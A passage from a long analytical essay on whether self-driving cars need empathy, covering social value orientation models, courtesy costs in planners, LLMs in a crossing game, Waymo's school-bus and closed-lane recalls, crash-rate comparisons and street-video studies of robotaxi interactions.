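Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a small hand-written controller so that readers can follow each calculation. In a one-step food task, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it to its partner when the weight on the partner's need reached about 0.91. When it shared, the agent ended with an energy level of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner ended with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

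In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food and carry it down a corridor. It began helping at a weight of 0.25, the lowest nonzero weight Sanyal tried. But when living and moving used more energy, the agent failed to rescue its partner in time at any weight up to 1. A weight that is high enough in one situation may therefore be too low in another. The agent also stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it a false signal about the partner.

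Sanyal argues that coupling isn't just a social reward under another name. The partner's distress disturbs the agent's own internal state before it plans, and no separate term rewards the partner's welfare. That is a real difference in the mechanism. But one of the four quantities in the agent's score is the coupled distress itself, which contributes

−0.4 × (own distress + λ × partner's distress)

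So the score does contain a penalty for the partner's distress, and λ sets its size.

### The same trade-off as an angle

Driving researchers often express social value orientation as an angle. In the model that Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used, a driver's utility is

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At an angle φ of 0°, the driver is egoistic and ignores the other's reward, as the indifferent sociopath in the neuroscientists' argument would. At 45°, the driver is prosocial and counts both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver counts only the other's. A competitive driver, at about −45°, gains from the other's loss. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies the angle to congestion at bottlenecks and includes a range in which drivers favour harm to themselves as well as to others.

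The affective condition in Yoshida and Man's experiment fits the same formula. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive number doesn't change which option scores best. The partner's need counts half as much as the agent's own, so tan φ = 0.5, which gives an angle of about 27° and weights of 0.89 for the agent and 0.45 for the partner. The agent with "affective empathy" therefore makes the same trade-off as a driver somewhat more than halfway from egoistic to prosocial. An engineer could give a car this weight on others' interests without giving it any needs of its own.

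Schwarting and colleagues used the angle mainly to predict what people would do. Their software calculates the path a driver would take at various angles and picks the angle whose path best matches the driver's actual movements. It treats traffic as a game in which each driver's best move depends on everyone else's. They tested it on 92 recorded merges on a US highway and compared it with a model that treats other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. The game model reduced the prediction error by 5% when they assumed that everyone was egoistic, by 18% when they used the best fixed angle for each driver, and by 25% when they updated the angle during the merge.

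In one of these merges, a driver left too little room for another car, dropped back to let it in, then closed the gap again. The driver's estimated angle went from egoistic to prosocial and back within seconds. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than other drivers. Such estimates probably reflect a driver's situation as much as their character.

A self-driving car can predict which drivers will be kind without being kind itself. In a simulated left turn, the car let two egoistic drivers pass and then turned in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down. This turn was ordinary cooperation, but a selfish car could use the same software to pick out generous drivers and push in front of them. The designers set the car's own angle separately from its predictions about other drivers, and Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a car could become more competitive while merging.

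### Courtesy as an extra cost

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that better models of people can make cars more aggressive. A planner that only predicts where people will go tends to stay out of their way. If it also calculates how they will respond to the car, it may cut in front of a driver because it predicts that the driver will brake.

Their remedy is to add a term to the cost function:

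total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost

The courtesy cost measures how much worse off another driver is than under some alternative. If a driver would have lost two seconds anyway and the car's manoeuvre makes it five, only the extra three count. If the manoeuvre makes the driver better off, the courtesy cost is zero. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people give more weight to losses than to gains.

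In simulation, the selfish car merged into a small gap and forced the driver behind to brake. As λ rose, the car left more room, until the driver behind could keep a steady speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind the other driver instead. At a junction, the selfish car turned left immediately, while the courteous one waited for an oncoming driver. The "human" driver was a program, though, and the car had the program's exact cost function.

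The term also depends on which alternative the engineers choose. Sun and colleagues tried three in a scene where a human driver wants to turn right into the path of the self-driving car: a world without the self-driving car, one in which it does everything it can to help, and one in which it carries on as before. The car slowed down and let the driver go with the first two alternatives, but went first with the third because the driver would have had to wait anyway.

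Choosing an alternative defines what other people may fairly expect, and the third choice can excuse anti-social driving. A car already tailgating a cyclist could keep doing so at no courtesy cost, since the cyclist would be no worse off than if the car carried on as before.

A large courtesy weight can also produce odd behaviour. In one scene, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the human driver could get past undisturbed. The courtesy weight applied only to that driver, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to be courteous to everyone on a busy road.

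Sun and colleagues also looked for courtesy in human driving. Their software inferred two cost functions from 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway, one with a courtesy term and one without, and used each to plan paths for another 53. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to what people had done and left more room for the driver behind. This supports the idea that drivers care about inconveniencing each other, but the researchers warn that the weight on courtesy inferred from human driving may not be the one we want in a car.

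### Making room as a group

Some favours require several drivers to cooperate. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained four self-driving cars to let another vehicle join a busy motorway. The joining vehicle can't stop and hits a barrier if it doesn't find a gap. The cars' reward uses the angle φ and a second angle that divides the weight given to others between self-driving cars and simulated human drivers.

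When each of the four self-driving cars considered only its own interests, most attempts by a human-driven vehicle to join failed. Most also failed when the cars considered only other self-driving cars, so a fleet can cooperate well internally and still treat everybody else badly. When all four cars also gave weight to human drivers, 12.2% of attempts failed, compared with 74.4% when only one did.

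The considerate cars had to slow down to open a gap, but both human-driven and self-driving vehicles travelled further on average than they did with egoistic cars. The best angle lay between pure selfishness and pure altruism. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), which uses the same kind of reward, also says that neither extreme is best.

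These figures are weaker evidence of altruism than they seem. Toghi and colleagues designed the scene so that one car could never make enough room by itself. They also gave by far the largest reward for a successful merge. The cars were therefore learning to do one favour that their designers had chosen, and might still drive inconsiderately around a cyclist.

*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* compares five courtesy strategies. Egoistic vehicles kept moderate and heavy traffic moving better than altruistic ones did, but they were less safe. Courteous vehicles could also benefit themselves, especially in heavy traffic.

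Newer work still uses social value orientation. *Learn2Drive* (2025), for example, aims to combine it with neural networks that control a car in real time. But *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) points out that a planner can weigh other people's objectives only if it knows them, and that inferring those objectives from behaviour remains an open problem.

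*SocialDriveGen* (2025) narrows concern for others to their safety and comfort, because drivers usually can't tell where another vehicle is going. That is enough for the cyclist, since a car can leave plenty of room without knowing where the cyclist is headed. *SocialDriveGen* also argues that a single angle can't distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who have little concern for anyone, including themselves.

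### Who goes first?

Most of these experiments deal with other vehicles, but *RACE-SM* (2024) notes that Crosato and colleagues have used the angle to vary how a car behaves toward pedestrians. For *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues had 96 participants play a computer game in pairs, with one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on a crossing path.

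Each player started with 50 points and lost some for speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gained another 50. A collision reset both scores to zero, and then the vehicle's player lost 100 points and the pedestrian's player lost 150.

The researchers estimated each player's angle from moment to moment in 3,456 games. In games that went well, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, as one player pressed ahead and the other gave way. A lower total meant both pressed ahead, and a higher total meant both held back. A car with a fixed, generous weight may therefore wait for a very polite pedestrian who is also waiting for the car.

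The researchers then put five language models in one player's place at 6,924 recorded moments. Given only a description of the game, four had a higher estimated collision risk than people, and the fifth was safe but too hesitant. Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions first didn't significantly improve their results, so attention to the other party wasn't enough, as in Yoshida and Man's cognitive condition. Telling the models to put safety first made them too timid.

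The researchers got better results with instructions based on three principles they had found in successful games. The players make the outcome clear early, one yields when the other presses ahead, and both respect whichever has the advantage. With these instructions, three models had a lower collision risk than people and still went first about as often. The researchers also trained small, fast models to behave this way and had them play live against people. The total score was nearly four times that of the baseline strategy and 43% higher than when two people played each other.

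This is strong evidence that explicit principles can improve coordination without the machine feeling anything. But the principle about advantage fits poorly with protecting vulnerable road users. Even when both started from equal positions, the vehicle was more likely to go first, which the researchers link to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. A car that adopted this norm on a real street would go first partly because pedestrians are afraid of being hit, and a bystander might see that as bullying even if traffic flowed smoothly.

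### Does a vulnerable body add anything?

Yoshida and Man's agents had to maintain their energy in all four conditions. The experiment varied what the agents could observe and whether the partner's need counted, but it never compared a vulnerable agent with an invulnerable one that gave its partner's need the same weight. It therefore does not show whether bodily vulnerability contributes anything.

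In the second and third worlds, the same food matters more to a hungrier agent because an agent's drive is the square of its distance from a target energy of 0. Suppose the possessor is at −0.2, the partner is at −0.6, and a portion of food adds 0.1. Eating cuts the possessor's drive from 0.04 to 0.01, a gain of 0.03. Passing cuts the partner's from 0.36 to 0.25, and half of that gain is 0.055, which is more than 0.03, so the possessor shares. If the partner is only at −0.3, half the gain is 0.025, which is less than 0.03, so the possessor eats. Giving priority to the needier agent in this way doesn't require a body, since a planner with no needs of its own could also square a cyclist's risk.

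Having needs can also make an agent less generous. If the agent with the food is itself at −0.6, it gains 0.11 by eating, twice what it gains by feeding an equally hungry partner. A car built on this principle would have a stronger reason to hurry past a cyclist when its battery was nearly empty.

The best argument for vulnerability is that concern might carry over better to unfamiliar situations. This depends on an agent using the same internal states to represent its own distress and someone else's. In a possible first step toward this, Wyrick (2025) reports in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* that small neural networks trained on a cooperative game developed shared representations of self and other. Wyrick compares these to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it performed.

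A separate test is needed to show whether such representations help in new cases. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a reinforcement-learning framework for studying such questions. In driving, the comparison suggested earlier, between a planner with internal states to protect and one without, could test both on an encounter with a person on horseback, a case absent from their training.

### A reward learned from drivers' pulses

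The nearest test of affective grounding in driving used people's physical responses instead of giving the car needs of its own. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) measured four people's pulses while each drove a simulated car around a maze for about 20 minutes. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers, and the pulse wave measured there gets smaller. A neural network learned to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view of the road. It predicted smaller waves, indicating more alarm, in scenes such as driving close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

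In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. An early signal like this is useful in training, because a program that loses points only for crashes gets no warning beforehand. McDuff and Kapoor combined the two kinds of reward:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

A larger pulse wave means the driver is calmer. The three tasks were to keep up speed, to travel far from the start and to reach a goal, and any collision ended the attempt with a penalty. The cars were rewarded for both the task and the predicted pulse, with λ setting the task's share. Intermediate values of λ worked best, such as 0.25, which gives the pulse three times the weight of the task. Cars trained with such a mixture learned faster than those trained on the task alone, and became cautious about collisions sooner. When λ was too low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

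McDuff and Kapoor also checked whether the network was just measuring the distance to the nearest wall. In the speed task, they replaced the predicted pulse with a reward for staying away from walls, and the car did worse. The pulse data seem to reflect more than distance, perhaps the danger of taking a bend too fast.

The experiment supports the idea that bodily signals can teach a machine caution, but the network models the driver's own alarm, not concern for others. The maze was made of walls and ramps, and the reward gave no weight to anyone else's outcome, which corresponds to a social value orientation angle of 0°. The car also had no internal state to protect, and McDuff and Kapoor stress that they weren't trying to model biological processes.

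Recording drivers' reactions in real traffic might add some concern for others, since most people are alarmed when they nearly hit a cyclist. But drivers stuck behind a cyclist may also be tense with impatience, and a car rewarded for avoiding whatever makes drivers tense could learn to squeeze past.

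## Official records of robotaxi violations and crashes

Robotaxis encounter school buses, cyclists and police officers on real streets every day, and regulators keep records of the violations and crashes that result. These records include situations that no researcher thought to simulate, but they are harder to interpret than academic simulations because companies publish much less about their software.

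### What companies disclose

Mobileye has published the formulas behind RSS, and nuTonomy's engineers have explained their rulebook, but Waymo has described its planner and supervisor only in general terms. Its public descriptions don't specify whether the planner weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's time or, if it does, how heavily.

How robotaxis behave is only indirect evidence of whether their ethical rules work. A low crash rate may come from sensors that cover every direction at once, and a violation may happen because the car failed to recognize a sign.

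Recall reports reveal more, because a company that finds a safety defect has to explain it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo disclosed that its cars have features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. This is an explicit rule for the benefit of other people on the road, though Waymo doesn't call it ethics. The rule also caused driverless cars to pass stopped school buses illegally.

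NHTSA can demand details that the public never sees. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo when a car may pass a stopped school bus, what part remote staff play in that decision, and how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. It also asked for video of each incident, along with the paths the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users.

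### A year of school-bus violations

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

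NHTSA opened its first inquiry on 17 October, after a media report about this incident. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix before its next regular software release, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

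School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a memo of 20 November from the lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas. The lawyer counted five violations since a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Some may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

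Four days later, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. By then, the district had documented 19 violations. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

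Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The recall report followed on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work because they already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the defect and reported no collisions.

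But the violations continued. School Transportation News reports that the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, and that the latest occurred two days before the district issued its statement.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Drawing on the regulator's filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential in the filing. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed.

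Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March." That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. For example, the earliest event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation.

Waymo's software fix may still have helped, even though NHTSA reported that most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was widely deployed for only about two months before Waymo finished the update, whereas later incidents could accumulate for much longer. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three.

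Austin's school district counted 19 robotaxi violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. The rate seems to have fallen, but a rule about stopping for children ought to bring it much closer to zero.

### Why the cars drove on

The cars usually slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on, so their software did have a rule for school buses. According to Waymo's recall report, the software wrongly prioritized clearing the path over staying stopped. The August 2025 software changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the planner then moved the car out of the way.

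In a rulebook, this would mean that "don't hold up a bus" ranked above "stay stopped while its lights are flashing". Waymo's fix reversed that order. Similarly, Censi and colleagues' test car had passed too close to a stationary vehicle because its clearance rule ranked too low.

The case shows a weakness in relying on rules. The courtesy feature had been in the cars before August and caused no known trouble until engineers changed the prediction software. A proof that the planner obeyed its rules would not have caught the problem, because such a proof depends on the planner receiving correct information.

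The fault is just as awkward for people who want machines to have empathy. It began in the part of the software that predicts what others intend, which is the part most like cognitive empathy, and it took effect through a feature designed to help other road users.

Affective empathy might still have helped. A driver alarmed by seeing children near a moving car would probably stay put even if he thought he was blocking the bus. Engineers could get a similar effect with a penalty that rises steeply near children, or with a hard constraint against moving while the bus's stop arm is out. The constraint is simpler, but neither would work if the car failed to recognize the bus.

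A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it.

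Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. The drivers of those five, like the assistant who gave the wrong answer, presumably had normal feelings about children. Some of the drivers may not have noticed the signals or known that the law applied to them, in which case concern for children would not have helped.

A rule for handling doubt would be more useful here. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary wait and 1,000 to driving past a bus that is loading children. It should then wait unless the probability that no children are boarding is above 99.9%. One remote worker's answer, given while several vehicles are passing, can hardly justify that much confidence.

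It is not yet publicly known what caused the other incidents after the fix. But people at Waymo made the most clearly moral decision in the case, and giving the cars feelings would not have changed it. The company knew that its cars were passing school buses and kept them on the road at the hours when children were boarding. One argument for doing so is that if robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians than other drivers do, replacing them with ordinary cars might put children in more danger. Still, the district had asked for a temporary pause, and the children bore the risk when Waymo refused.

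### Closed lanes and police officers

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a second series of violations. Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported that the software had failed to recognize the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

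Waymo updated the software and began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes another eight times. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo released another update on 6 November and that three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones a few days later.

California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because of the workers in those zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488. Nobody was hurt in these events.

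These repeated failures support the neuroscientists' premise that nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. Engineers had a rule about construction zones and revised it, but the cars still mishandled some arrangements of cones. However, much of the trouble was that the cars failed to recognize what was in front of them, and more empathy for road workers would not have improved that.

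The day after those three cars entered the closed lanes, another Waymo came up behind a rolling roadblock. In this manoeuvre, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew removes debris. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan uses the incident to argue that driving is social behaviour and not just a matter of following rules. Hogan didn't know what a rolling roadblock was on first meeting one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. The software lacked this ability to guess what the officers wanted, which is cognitive empathy rather than sympathy, since sympathy for the police wouldn't tell a driver what their weaving means.

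Waymo issued another recall on the same day to improve how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Most human drivers would remember an instruction to wait even after losing sight of the officer. Waymo had completed the recall update by 6 November.

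### In the way of fire crews

A car that blocks an emergency crew is driving anti-socially even if it hits nobody. San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work in 2023. Some cars stopped in front of fire engines, and some drove into emergency scenes. In one case, firefighters broke a robotaxi's window to keep the car from running over their hoses. It belonged to Cruise, which General Motors has since closed.

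Many of these cars stopped because their software could not determine how to proceed. Stopping is usually the safest choice for the passengers and people nearby, so a planner that calculates risk only for surrounding road users will tend to favour it, even when it delays an ambulance for someone several streets away.

Empathy has the same limitation because it is biased towards people who are close. A rule that requires the car to keep out of the way of emergency vehicles can cover someone the car will never detect. But the rule has to be ranked correctly against the other rules, and Waymo's feature for priority vehicles was not.

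### Violations by design

Waymo didn't intend its cars to pass school buses, but Tesla deliberately programmed its Full Self-Driving software to break a traffic law. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because the software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise the car and remains responsible for it.

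The feature worked only at all-way stops where every road had a low speed limit, and only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature and removed it with a software update.

Gerdes and Thornton observe that human drivers treat traffic law as a penalty to weigh against other goals, which also describes this feature well. Rolling through a junction is dangerous because the car may fail to detect a pedestrian whom a full stop would protect. If the junction really is empty, rolling through it harms nobody, and few bystanders would call it callous.

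Tesla's later driving profiles are harder to defend. In October 2025 the company released one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other settings. This saves time for the person in the car, but everyone nearby has to deal with it. The profile resembles the selfish end of the "ethical knob", but doesn't carry the higher insurance premium.

The name and description of a Tesla driving profile show that explicit rules can make a car more aggressive if customers want that. We can't tell from them how many crashes the profile causes, and the driver can still intervene. The company and its customers chose the aggressive behaviour, so a lack of empathy in the software isn't needed to explain it.

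### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's newest safety figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which cover more than 220 million miles through March.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Miles |
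|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 270 million |
| Airbag deployed | 82% fewer | 270 million |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 270 million |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer | 220 million |
| Cyclist injured | 84% fewer | 220 million |
| Motorcyclist injured | 84% fewer | 220 million |

Waymo makes this comparison by estimating how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. The 82% reduction in injury crashes amounts to 841 fewer crashes, so the estimate for human drivers must be about 1,026 and the robotaxis' total about 185.

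The numbers are much smaller for the most serious crashes. Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. A few more serious crashes would noticeably change the percentage, but they would not eliminate such a large difference.

Waymo produced these figures itself, which is a reason for caution. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, also studied about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% lower rate for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Waymo's results were less favourable in Austin.

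Waymo also has fewer insurance claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers in general. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the robotaxis' newer equipment explains little of the gap. Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on some of its safety research (Quartz, 2026), so not all the evidence from insurers is independent.

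The size of the benefit depends on which crashes researchers count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. Crash totals can also mislead. Waymo's total in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

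The comparison has other limits:

- Waymo's cars drive only on roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to other places.
- Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets, so the figures say little about freeways, where its cars have had so much trouble with closed lanes.
- The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A robotaxi can beat that average without driving as considerately as a careful person would.
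- The results describe Waymo. They can't vouch for other companies' robotaxis or for driver-assistance systems.

Even with these limits, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong. Waymo describes a journal paper with similar results over 56.7 million miles, including 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

The figures for people outside the car are the most relevant to the comparison with sociopaths. Geisslinger's selfish planner protected vulnerable road users less well than the ethical one. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is at least as large for pedestrians and cyclists as for injury crashes overall, whereas one might expect it to be smaller for those groups if Waymo's planner were equally selfish.

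The crash rates are strong evidence against the prediction that a car without feelings will injure more people than a driver who has them. They don't prove that the planner gives pedestrians extra weight, because human drivers often hit pedestrians they don't see, and better sensors alone could produce a big improvement.

### How a safer car can look callous

A robotaxi fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still commit violations that would appall parents, such as passing stopped school buses. In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and robotaxis injure 18. The robotaxis also pass 50 stopped school buses, each time with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child. Those violations add 0.005 expected injuries, too few to detect in a total of 18.

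The chance might really be that low. Waymo says in its recall report that the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past the buses. A distracted human driver who passes a bus at full speed is probably much more dangerous.

Children and parents can't see what the car has detected. Children learn that traffic stops for a school bus, and they rely on this when they step into the road. A car that drives past a stopped bus breaks a fair expectation and may frighten people, which makes it anti-social even if it was unlikely to hit anyone. For the same reason, the law requires drivers to stop rather than letting them judge how risky it would be to continue.

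Crash rates measure what Gerdes and Thornton call consequences, while violation records show whether a car meets what they call duties. A company that looks only at crash rates may decide that a violation hardly matters. Waymo did treat its school bus violations as grounds for a recall, but Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief cited the company's pedestrian record alongside the announcement.

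Scale also makes the violations more conspicuous. A fault in shared software can appear in 3,067 cars at once, whereas a person who illegally passes a school bus is only one driver making a mistake. People who see several videos of the fault may reasonably conclude that the cars don't care. Shared software also let Waymo update every car in less than two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

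These records don't show whether robotaxis illegally pass school buses more often than human drivers do. Researchers would need to divide the violations by the number of stopped buses the robotaxis encountered, a figure NHTSA requested. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give that rate.

An injury count is of little use in judging whether a car drove considerately. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

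The crash counts as one injury in the statistics. Perhaps no driver could have avoided it once the child appeared, but a considerate driver would already have slowed down when they saw the school, the children and the double-parked cars. To judge the Waymo by that standard, investigators need to know how fast it was going before the child came into view.

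## Street video and observers' judgements of how self-driving cars behave

Drivers and pedestrians mostly settle who goes first by watching each other move. A car whose movements they can't interpret may obstruct or frighten them even if it obeys every traffic law. Some researchers therefore film self-driving cars in traffic or ask other road users about them, because a speed log can show whether a car slowed down before a child ran out, but not what people nearby thought the car was about to do.

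### Eleven seconds at the kerb

*The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts testing self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the scenes. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

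Each of these movements is defensible by itself. Slowing down near people at the kerb is careful, and so is stopping for them. But the family took the slowing as an offer to let them cross and declined it. The car stopped anyway, and when they finally accepted, it drove at them. A human driver who did this would seem rude or inattentive.

*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) lists five elements of movement that people use to negotiate: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine them to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. For example, a driver who wants to let someone merge can ease off early so the other driver sees the gap growing. Easing off late looks like hesitation, even if it leaves the same gap.

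Timing matters most at the four-way stops common in American cities, where drivers have to agree on who arrived first. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that when Brown filmed there, the self-driving cars stopped and took a very long time to start again. Sometimes they started at the same moment as another car and stopped again, leaving the other driver unsure whether they were going. People clear up this confusion with a gesture, the horn or a glance, but a car with no one in the driver's seat has nobody to wave another driver through.

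Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who rode and filmed self-driving shuttle buses, also found that a sudden halt may be the safest choice technically but frustrates people who are in a hurry. Pelikan points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so although stopping may be a neutral fallback for the software, other people read it as a signal and act on it.

These videos are good evidence of how misunderstandings arise, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because enthusiasts decided what to film and upload, and Brown's team chose a limited number of scenes to study in depth.

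### Measurements at all-way stops

In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) looked for such problems in recordings made by Waymo and Lyft self-driving cars. At junctions with a stop sign on every approach, they found pairs of vehicles whose paths met and measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the meeting point and the second reaching it. They also calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to avoid a collision. The table shows the averages for vehicles whose paths crossed.

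| Who went first, then second | Time gap, Waymo data | Time gap, Lyft data | Braking needed, Waymo data | Braking needed, Lyft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 4.08 s | 4.68 s | 0.53 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| Human, self-driving | 5.33 s | 7.35 s | 0.39 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |
| Self-driving, human | 3.83 s | 3.85 s | 0.69 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |

The self-driving cars were slow to take their turn. After a human driver had crossed, a Waymo took about 30% longer to go than another human driver would, and a Lyft car took 57% longer.

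Rahmani and colleagues treat the braking figure partly as a measure of the first vehicle's selfishness, since it shows how hard that vehicle made the second one brake. By this measure, the cautious self-driving cars were more selfish than human drivers. The human driver behind had to brake at 0.69 m/s² when a Waymo went first, compared with 0.53 m/s² when a human did, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers suspect the cause was confusion rather than selfishness, because drivers who can't tell whether a car is yielding may brake late. That fits Brown's videos, though position data can't show what anyone was thinking. The braking was also gentle, far below the 4 m/s² in the earlier RSS example.

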